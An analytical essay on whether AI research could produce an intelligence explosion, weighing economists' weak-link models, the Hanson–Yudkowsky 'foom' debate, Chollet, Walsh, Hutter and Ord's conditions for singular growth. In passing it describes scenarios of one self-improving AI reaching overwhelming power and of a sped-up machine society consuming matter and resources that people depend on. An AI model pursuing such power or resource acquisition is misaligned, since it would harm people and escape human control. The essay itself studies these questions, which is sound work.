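Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. In the 1960s William Baumol explained that services such as live music become relatively expensive because other industries become more productive, while a string quartet still needs four players. Aghion and colleagues apply this to AI. They argue that when doing more of one task can't make up for a lack of another, growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. They observe that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the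 Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls tasks that limit overall output weak links. He writes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate economic growth, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

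Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) try to estimate the delay in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that automation helped past growth mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, and they simulate the future with a model fitted to US history. According to Markus' Academy, a series of online economics lectures, explosive growth is possible in their model, but weak links delay it by about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they also find output is 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

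However, these forecasts are about the economy rather than AI, the subject of the singularity hypothesis. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Software accounts for only about 2% of US output, so by the arithmetic of the ten tasks, even infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). That small gain would be compatible with an intelligence explosion inside a few data centres. Aghion and colleagues include a case in which an AI's cognitive abilities explode while physical tasks hold back the production of goods.

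Weak links can stop the explosion itself only if they lie inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list three possible weak links: human judgement about what to try, high-quality data, and compute for training models, running them and doing experiments. The most disputed question is to what extent more or better AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

The best reply is that the share of unautomated work need not stay at a tenth. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the limit rises from 10 times to 20. If it takes over nine-tenths, the limit rises to 100, and if it takes over everything, the limit disappears. The outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and the historical record is a poor guide to that. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades in which no machine could do research, so their 75-year figure is extrapolated from a different kind of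 automation.

Partial automation limits growth if tasks are strong complements, but it may not if tasks substitute for one another more easily, so that plenty of one can partly make up for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues work out a version of this second case in which half the tasks in research and half the tasks in goods production are automated. Growth still becomes infinite at a finite date, provided that a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%.

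Even so, the weak-link argument is the strongest of the economists' objections, because it works even if research doesn't get harder. A single essential task that AI can neither do nor avoid would turn runaway progress into a one-time speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, but afterwards research would slow down as ideas got harder to find, just as human research does.

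Some weak links come from physics. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for further gains. Thorstad points to chips, where transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits rule out infinite growth, which few people expect anyway, and slow the two chip loops. They are much less of an obstacle to improving software on existing chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows far more efficient thinking than today's data centres achieve. No known physical law contradicts Davidson and Houlden's guess that software could still improve by at least six factors of ten, though the guess may be wrong.

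### One system or many firms

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that machines able to replace workers would make the economy grow much faster, but he doesn't expect one of them to leave everyone else behind. In late 2008 he debated this with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They used the word "foom" for a sudden leap in which one AI improves itself from modest ability to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky thought this could take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

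Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements, made in many places, and very little from single great insights. Firms copy these improvements, buy them from one another or hire the people who made them. A project that had 1% of the world's research capacity and could use nobody else's results would have to be 100 times as productive as the others just to keep up. Hanson also thought that intelligence depends mostly on a large stock of knowledge and specialized skills, which takes a long time to build, and much less on a clever central design.

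One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. The team produced the mouse and early forms of hypertext and shared on-screen editing, and demonstrated them in 1968. The group was brilliant and had a real lead, but its deliberate attempt at recursive self-improvement didn't lead to runaway progress. Other organisations took up the ideas and developed them.

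Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A mouse speeds up a small part of an engineer's work but doesn't improve the brain that does the rest. An AI that rewrites the program it thinks with would improve the most important part. This is itself a weak-link argument, with the human brain as the weak link. It is a good reply to the Engelbart example, but it doesn't address Hanson's broader point that rivals would learn from the AI's discoveries.

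He also pointed out that human brains have much the same basic design as chimpanzee brains, but the differences let humans take over the planet, and chimpanzees couldn't buy or copy what humans had. A few improvements to a general design might therefore be worth more than any amount of accumulated detail. In 2017 he saw support for this in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that success at it is little evidence of how many separate tools a general intelligence needs.

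Language models have since provided some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One fairly simple design, trained at great scale, has replaced many specialized programs, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's view. But the models get much of their ability from a huge stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's view, and he has so far been right about how AI spreads. Leads have been short since early 2024, typically about seven weeks on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

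Competition might even slow progress. Aghion and colleagues model innovations that take two steps, where machines do the first and people do the second. If new inventions replace old ones almost at once, no firm can earn back what it spent on the human step, so firms stop paying for it and growth tapers off. The effect disappears if machines can do both steps.

Hanson's objection still counts against one system outpacing the rest of the world, but it doesn't rule out an explosion spread over many firms. If they all use AI to do research and learn from one another, the whole industry can accelerate even though no firm gets far ahead. Sharing discoveries would even help, because firms would waste less effort repeating each other's work.

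Acceleration could also undermine the pattern Hanson relies on. When algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a firm that is seven weeks ahead has algorithms about 13% more efficient than its rival's. If efficiency doubled every month, a firm with the same lead would have algorithms about three times as efficient. Rivals would have to copy discoveries much faster to stay as close as they are now. A firm whose researchers are programs on its own computers may also keep its discoveries secret more easily.

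## Objections from computer science about the limits of prediction

The economists' objections concern the resources needed for each further improvement. Several computer scientists object that prediction and intelligence themselves have limits, which a machine would reach no matter how few resources research required.

### What no machine can predict well

The weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in the measured starting conditions grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every T days, making the measurements k times as accurate keeps the forecast useful for T × log₂(k) days longer. With an illustrative doubling time of two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly 2^10, and measuring a million times more accurately adds about 40. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) cites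 a doubling time of five days from a 1966 model of the atmosphere. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would add about 50 days.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this formula implies. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error added two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, no amount of improvement could add more than four days in total.

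However, experts have been wrong about how much machines can do within such limits. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, forecasting the weather from past records was once estimated to require about 10^30 years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. This is probably because their training data leave out small, fast movements of air. The models learn how these movements affect large weather patterns without simulating them, and so avoid the fastest-growing errors. A version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while a version that forecasts in one-hour steps, and so has to follow faster changes, stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

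In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, researchers adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until it reproduced the weather that actually followed. Its forecasts then stayed skilful for at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim (2026) report in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that the adjustments reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average, but reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

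Randomness sets a firmer limit than chaos. Yudkowsky illustrates this limit with coins in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A simple rule can learn the bias of an unfair coin within a few hundred flips, but no method can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. Measured by cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for language models, the average error for a fair coin cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, however intelligent the predictor.

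Some things also change in response to a prediction. If a forecaster announces which hand a person is about to raise, the person can raise the other one. For any predictor that a computer can run, a programmer can write a second program that runs the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor is wrong about that program every time. Real opponents can rarely read a rival's forecast so exactly, but they can act at random, for example by tossing a coin and hiding the result, which even a superintelligence would guess correctly only half the time.

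Other facts stay unknown until somebody measures them. If two theories fit every observation so far but predict different results for the next one, thinking harder may not show which is right. Yudkowsky grants that any general learner needs some experience of a specific problem, but he points out that it may not need much, and that gathering it might take three days rather than three decades.

These limits rule out a machine that foresees everything, but improving AI may not require one. Developing a better training method doesn't require forecasting the weather, and engineers often control unpredictable systems without forecasting them. A thermostat, for example, just responds to the current temperature. Developers cannot predict the value of each of the billions of parameters in a trained network, but average error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows.

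AI can even make discoveries about turbulent systems without forecasting them. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and did not have to predict the motion of any actual fluid.

The need for experiments is harder to avoid. A proposal for a new training method is a guess about what will happen in a training run, and the only sure way to check that guess is to do the run.

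### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. According to MIRI's reply, he holds that intelligence is tied to a body, an environment and a culture. Octopus and human intelligence, for example, are each suited to their own way of life. He concludes that improving only the brain achieves little, and points out that even people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over their surroundings. He also argues that most of humanity's problem-solving ability lies in its books, tools and institutions, so civilization as a whole improves AI, and no single mind could take over the job.

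Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems come from worlds without any regularity, where a thousand heads in a row tell us nothing about the next flip. In a world with patterns, some methods are plainly more general than others:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of coin.
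- Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), suits a coin with any fixed bias.
- A person can also notice that heads and tails alternate.
- Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a short program produces.

Yudkowsky also thinks we can infer little about machines from the limits of clever people, because human brains are all so similar. Such an inference would be like concluding that people cannot reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees cannot build rockets. He again cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one system can outdo a whole culture. This example is weaker than he suggests, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation, so AlphaGo Zero had its complete environment inside the machine. Chollet's argument is stronger where the environment is a laboratory or a market.

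Chollet also argues that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide tools for further discoveries, yet its progress has not exploded. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), which developed this argument earlier, modelled a scientific field as a fixed pool of discoveries, each of which has a random value and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with the same amount of effort to spend, and each chooses the most valuable discoveries still within reach. In his simulation, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress, so a self-improving AI would soon stagnate without growing computing resources.

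This result depends largely on the assumption that the pool of possible discoveries is fixed. Chollet acknowledges that progress would be proportional to effort if discoveries were unlimited. He also accepts that new ideas open up new fields, but he assumes that these ideas come from a fixed pool too. Even in his model, an AI could accelerate at first if the pool were large enough. So the model shows that AI research would eventually slow down if discoveries are limited, but it doesn't settle whether research would speed up before then. Davidson and Houlden make a similar assumption, but guess that the limit is still far away.

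Yudkowsky agrees that recent science has progressed roughly linearly, which he blames on bureaucracy without offering much evidence. He has a better reply to Chollet's more general claim that bottlenecks keep self-improving systems from growing exponentially. The world economy is a self-improving system, and it has grown exponentially for a long time because people keep finding ways around its bottlenecks. Science has also had to rely on human brains, which scientific discoveries have not made faster. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might speed up AI progress only 50-fold, but that would still be an enormous change.

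In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving. He expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This is the economists' weak-link argument, and it doesn't depend on his claims about bodies or the no free lunch theorem.

Some of what he wrote in 2017 is out of date. He described AI systems as specialized in extremely narrow tasks, but the same general language models now write software, forecast events and prove theorems. AI has also solved famous problems that exceptionally clever people had failed to solve. His point about civilization has held up better. Language models learned their mathematics from human writing, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work that he and a colleague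 had done. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Walsh's arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Yampolskiy (2017) replied to each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

Walsh argues that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it, and he considers this one of his strongest points. A program that learns to recognize speech doesn't learn to design better learning algorithms. People, too, find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. Walsh added that deep-learning algorithms had not, at the time, improved themselves, and that every advance in their design had come from people.

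Yampolskiy answers that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He still calls the objection probably the strongest of the six, because it remains speculation that such a machine could make its successor more intelligent.

The historical part of Walsh's argument no longer holds. Ord lists several cases in which AI has improved the tools of AI research, including better optimization algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training. OpenAI now says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The conceptual part still holds, because a model can get much better at a task without improving as much at research.

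Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold beyond which improvement takes off. Yampolskiy defends the threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a general-purpose computer can, and vice versa. But a 1950s computer with unlimited memory would also meet that standard, and the computers of that era did not cause an intelligence explosion. A more practical reply to Walsh is that people do most AI research today, so machines begin to matter to the feedback loop as they approach the ability of human researchers, though this change would be gradual rather than a sharp threshold.

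Two more of Walsh's arguments concern limits that no intelligence can overcome, such as the speed of light and the difficulty of certain computations. Suppose a computer looks for the shortest route through a set of cities by checking every possible order. If it can handle 20 cities in a day, a computer a million times faster can handle only 24 in the same time, because the number of orders grows so quickly with each added city. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve every case.

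These limits are real, but machines could still improve a great deal within them. Shortcuts can find nearly perfect routes through thousands of cities, and Walsh himself notes that much of AI relies on such methods. People regularly solve particular cases of undecidable problems. Yampolskiy adds that a machine doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to be superintelligent. Walsh is surely right that even a superhuman machine will be unable to solve some problems, but this doesn't settle whether a machine could become far more intelligent than people before reaching those limits.

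His argument from diminishing returns uses a series in which each improvement is half the size of the last, like the one Chalmers gives. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But this offers little support for an explosion, since that sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10.

### Running faster and being more intelligent

Walsh's remaining argument, adapted from Vinge, is that faster hardware alone doesn't produce greater intelligence, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tested this on a simulated dog, and that some computers failed at live speech recognition only because they were too slow. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine might also have more powerful mental representations than people, so speed need not be its only advantage.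 A dog is also a poor comparison for a machine that can already do research. Current language models solve harder problems when they reason for longer, so a faster model can give better answers in the same amount of time.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, separates a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. A program that always gives the same answers as another, but faster, isn't obviously more intelligent.

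Hutter imagines a society of minds that run as software in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their world equally, the minds notice no change unless they can look outside, where people seem to slow down. If the speed grew hyperbolically, the minds could live through an endless future before a fixed date on our calendar, and to them the outside world would seem to stop.

People outside would see the virtual society speed up. For a while they could record what happened and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up. The society's messages might also look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no visible pattern. People could watch from a safe distance if the society built ever more efficient computers from a fixed amount of matter. But if it kept turning more matter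 into computers, it would compete with them for resources, and they might have nowhere to flee.

If extra computing power sped up the minds inside a computer, neither they nor the people outside would necessarily observe an intelligence explosion. The minds might feel no cleverer than before, and the people would soon be unable to tell great intelligence from mere fast activity. Hutter also considers using the extra computing power to add more minds instead. Each mind would remain as limited as before, but the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

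A third possibility is to speed up the minds but not their surroundings. The minds would have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they would receive less new information per hour of thought. Of Hutter's cases, this is the most similar to automated AI research. To a researcher that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, a week-long training run would feel like seven months.

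Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. Skill at noughts and crosses has one, since perfect players can differ only in speed. On Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages performance over all computable environments, AIXI has the highest possible score. He doubts that people are anywhere near that limit but says he cannot rule it out.

His distinction weakens any argument that moves directly from faster computers to superior minds. Ord draws a similar distinction when he calls the result of the recent growth models a labour explosion. But the distinction does not show that speed alone would be harmless. A society of ordinary minds running 1,000 times as fast could do 1,000 years of thinking in one year, even if none of them became cleverer.

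Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms. Eth and Davidson later challenged that judgement in their work on software progress, at least as to how much research a fixed stock of chips could support.

### Fields where computers can check the answers

Critics today argue that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, and that this success may not spread to other work. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A proof checker or a set of software tests can provide millions of scores quickly, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. These critics rarely claim that AI has reached a ceiling.

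In a 2026 guest post on the blog *Noahpinion*, the futurist Ramez Naam writes that narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is now emerging in the most formal parts of mathematics, but he doesn't see broad superintelligence. Even the best models need far more training data than people do, learn poorly from continuing experience and fail at some tasks that people find easy.

Much of AI research is also easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a new algorithm reaches the same error with less compute. The feedback loop might therefore run on narrow capabilities alone. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. For progress in algorithms to sustain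 itself, the direct effect of existing methods and the effect through narrow capabilities must add up to more than 1. This is the condition from their baseline model, with narrow capabilities in place of capabilities as a whole. Because broad capabilities aren't part of the condition, progress in algorithms can keep accelerating even if progress in broad capabilities doesn't.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the two effects add up to 1.2, so each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 0.2%. Suppose also that efficiency gains become less useful for broad ability, so each 1% gain lowers the elasticity of broad ability to efficiency by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues call this change in the elasticity a superelasticity, which here is −0.3. Broad ability accelerates only if the two effects and the superelasticity add up to more than 1, and here they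 add up to 0.9. By the time efficiency has grown a thousandfold, its growth rate has quadrupled, but the growth rate of broad ability has halved.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They suggest that the superelasticity for broad ability could be negative if a shortage of data holds AI back in practical fields other than improving algorithms. They estimate a value close to zero only for AI ability as a whole, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. This estimate doesn't settle the value for broad ability, because benchmarks need answers that can be scored, so the index could miss the kind of ability that lags behind.

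The 2026 results in mathematics fit the pattern. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. No other field has such a complete automatic test of whether an answer is right.

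Theoretical physics is a slightly harder case, because a proof checker usually cannot verify a calculation about the physical world. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the errors were in the human solutions. This shows that AI's success extends beyond formal proof. But the researchers chose well-defined problems with definite answers, so the test provides little evidence of whether AI can decide which problems are worth working on.

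Forecasting is better evidence that gains spread to tasks whose results can't be checked immediately. AI systems have caught up with professional forecasters on some kinds of questions, even though nobody can check a forecast until the event happens. But forecasts eventually get a clear score, unlike much managerial, legal and scientific work.

AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

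These figures are weak evidence about broad ability, because they depend partly on how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganize their work. If AI could do most office work tomorrow, the effect would take some time to appear in productivity statistics. The survey also covers years when models were much less capable than those of late 2026. The figures do count against any claim that AI's success in mathematics has already transformed ordinary work.

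Researchers could test this directly by tracking successive models on two sets of tasks, one that computers can score and one scored by expert judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. If broad ability keeps up, a given gain on the first set should come with as large a gain on the second as it did in earlier models. If the gain on the second set shrinks relative to the first, that would suggest a negative superelasticity. An especially informative test would be to train a model further only on mathematics and code, then evaluate it on tasks such as planning a laboratory project or handling a difficult negotiation.

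Cunningham and colleagues also want data linking AI use on particular tasks to firms' output, which would help separate slow adoption from lack of ability. They describe one way the gap could close quickly. A narrow system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such a model could learn skills on the job, even in fields where nobody can produce millions of scored examples.

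## Rapid acceleration without a singularity

Ord argued in August 2026 that AI research could speed up sharply, and keep speeding up for a while, without heading toward a singularity. This differs from both the runaway self-improvement that believers expect and the slowdown that doubters expect. Power-law growth models exclude this possibility because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord arrives at this possibility first by changing the equation, and then by dropping the assumption that each improvement immediately speeds up further research.

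### Between exponential and singular growth

Some speeds of growth rise faster than the level reached, but more slowly than the level raised to any power above 1. The simplest case is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm and A starts above 1. The solution is the double exponential A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. If we choose the unit of time so that the logarithm of A doubles every year, A squares every year. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion in the fifth year.

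This growth never becomes singular because its doubling times add up to infinity. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third about a third as long as the first, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take forever. Moravec found that a small change to the equation, squaring the logarithmic factor, brings the singularity back. With dA/dt = A (log A)², successive doublings from 2 take times proportional to 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1.

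The general test is an integral. If f(A) is the speed of growth at level A and is always positive, the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

and growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also prefers the logarithmic form because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This is a weak reason to choose one curve over the other, because finite resources would stop a double exponential too. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares every year passes the number of atoms in the observable universe in its ninth year. Kurzweil derives the double exponential in a second way, by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially. That acceleration comes partly from outside money, so it isn't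 self-sustaining.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* uses Aghion and colleagues' terms for two kinds of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises forever without limit, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. But he concedes that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind, and that crowding or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. He would have treated the matter as a footnote, but the length of the feedback loop makes the zone much wider.

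### Why rounds matter

Humans or machines have to design and train an AI before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but in AI research they can last months or years.

If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. The table compares two hypothetical cases that both start at a level of 1. In the first, each round takes a year and adds the square of the current level. In the second, the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, and each adds 1.

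| Rounds completed | Fixed rounds, huge gains: time | Level | Shrinking rounds, small gains: time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 2 years | 6 | 9 months | 3 |
| 3 | 3 years | 42 | 10.5 months | 4 |
| 5 | 5 years | 3,263,442 | 11.6 months | 6 |
| 10 | 10 years | about 10^208 | 11.99 months | 11 |
| Infinitely many | never | – | 12 months | infinite |

If the gains in the first case fed back continuously, the level would become infinite after one year. With yearly rounds, the level is only 2 after one year and never becomes infinite.

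Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on the gains in ability. Growth is singular if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

In words, the total time for all the rounds must be finite, and the total gains must exceed every limit. He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite stretch into infinitely many steps. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

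The Zeno condition is the hard one to meet, because rounds can keep getting shorter and still take unlimited time in total. This would happen if they took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The condition on gains is easier to meet, since gains can even shrink from round to round as long as their sum has no limit.

Ord gets the theorem's result without assuming discrete generations of models, using a smooth equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level reached a fixed time earlier. Over any period as long as the delay, that speed depends only on levels already reached, which are finite.

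The doubling time is also not enough to tell whether growth could become singular. In the first case above, the level takes a year to double at the start and only about 34 days by the fifth round, although every round still takes a year. Falling doubling times show that growth is faster than exponential, but it could become singular only if generation times also fell.

Still, the table also shows that whether growth becomes singular has little to do with how large the values get. The first case never becomes singular but passes three million in five years. The second goes to infinity, but it has only reached 41 after 40 rounds. The last of those rounds takes about 29 millionths of a second, which is too short for any machine to design and train its successor.

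### The retraining objection

Training is the clearest limit on generation time in software. Developers usually train a new leading model from scratch, which takes about three months. Some skeptics conclude that this delay would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that developers can use efficiency gains to save time as well as to improve models. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. The length of a run is also partly a choice, and finishing early is worth more when a model will be out of date within weeks. Some improvements, such as better prompts and software around an existing model, don't require a new model.

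Davidson estimates the resulting delay in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before its pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers also have to halve the training time to double the pace of the whole loop. This uses up a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so the fastest scenarios slow the most in proportion.

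This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as automation spreads. Davidson also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in this model. Infinity here only marks the end of the explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
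|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Some of the extra time is spent waiting for training runs, and some arises because the versions with retraining also take half the compute away from the search for better algorithms. Davidson concludes that if training runs still take three months when an explosion begins, it is unlikely to finish within ten months unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

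The reply refutes the claim that retraining stops acceleration from starting. It doesn't show that a singularity would follow, because that would require training to keep getting shorter forever, and Ord points out that Eth and Davidson don't suggest it could. The reply also assumes that developers can divide a training run among more and more chips.

There is a limit to how far they can do this. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) derives it from latency, the unavoidable delay in each calculation. A network processes its training text in batches. It has to pass each batch forward through its layers in order and then work backwards to adjust them, which takes at least 4Lt, where L is the number of layers and t is the delay of one matrix multiplication. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens, a common rule of thumb, in batches of b tokens, therefore needs at least

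80 × N × L × t / b

The number of chips doesn't appear in this formula, so buying more of them can't lower the minimum.

With illustrative values of a trillion parameters, 100 layers, a delay of ten millionths of a second and batches of ten million tokens, the minimum training time is about 2.2 hours, roughly a thousandth of three months. The minimum may therefore be far below present training times. For a model with ten times as many parameters, it is at least ten times as long unless the batches are larger or the model has fewer layers.

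Other parts of a round may be harder to shorten. If a model learns from tasks that take it a day to attempt, each new set of scores takes at least a day to produce. Experiments have to run before anyone can act on their results. New chip factories take years to build, and Ord thinks developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips would take decades.

At the other extreme, an AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds. But this improves only a small part of the system, and Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A very short loop can't sustain the whole process of improvement unless it can improve every important part of the system.

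### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth becomes super-exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

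Suppose, with made-up figures, that each round of improvement doubles ability. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, but no round can take less than a month. Without that minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 60 months, and ability would become infinite. With the minimum, growth is the same for the first 12 rounds, which take about 56 months and multiply ability by 4,096. Each later round takes one month, so ability then grows 4,096-fold every year. At 60 months, ability is about 65,000 times the starting level, compared with 32 times if every round had taken 12 months, the original human pace.

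So a model with a singularity can predict most of an explosion well even though ability never becomes infinite. The phases depend on each round multiplying ability by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its minimum.

Ord describes several possible ceilings on the growth of intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, and would lose games if its opponent started with too great an advantage. Growth could stop well below that level, at the best that silicon chips can do, or the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute. It might also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. An intelligence explosion therefore need not produce anything close to a perfect mind, and two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

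Training data could be one of the first limits that AI progress reaches. Much practical knowledge is not written down, and some depends on a particular workplace or situation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, and that this will stop working once AI surpasses them. It predicts that progress will slow but not stop, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of better than human quality. This argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can score the attempts. Ord thinks that where there is no reliable score, progress may level off even with unlimited compute. There is not yet decisive evidence for either view.

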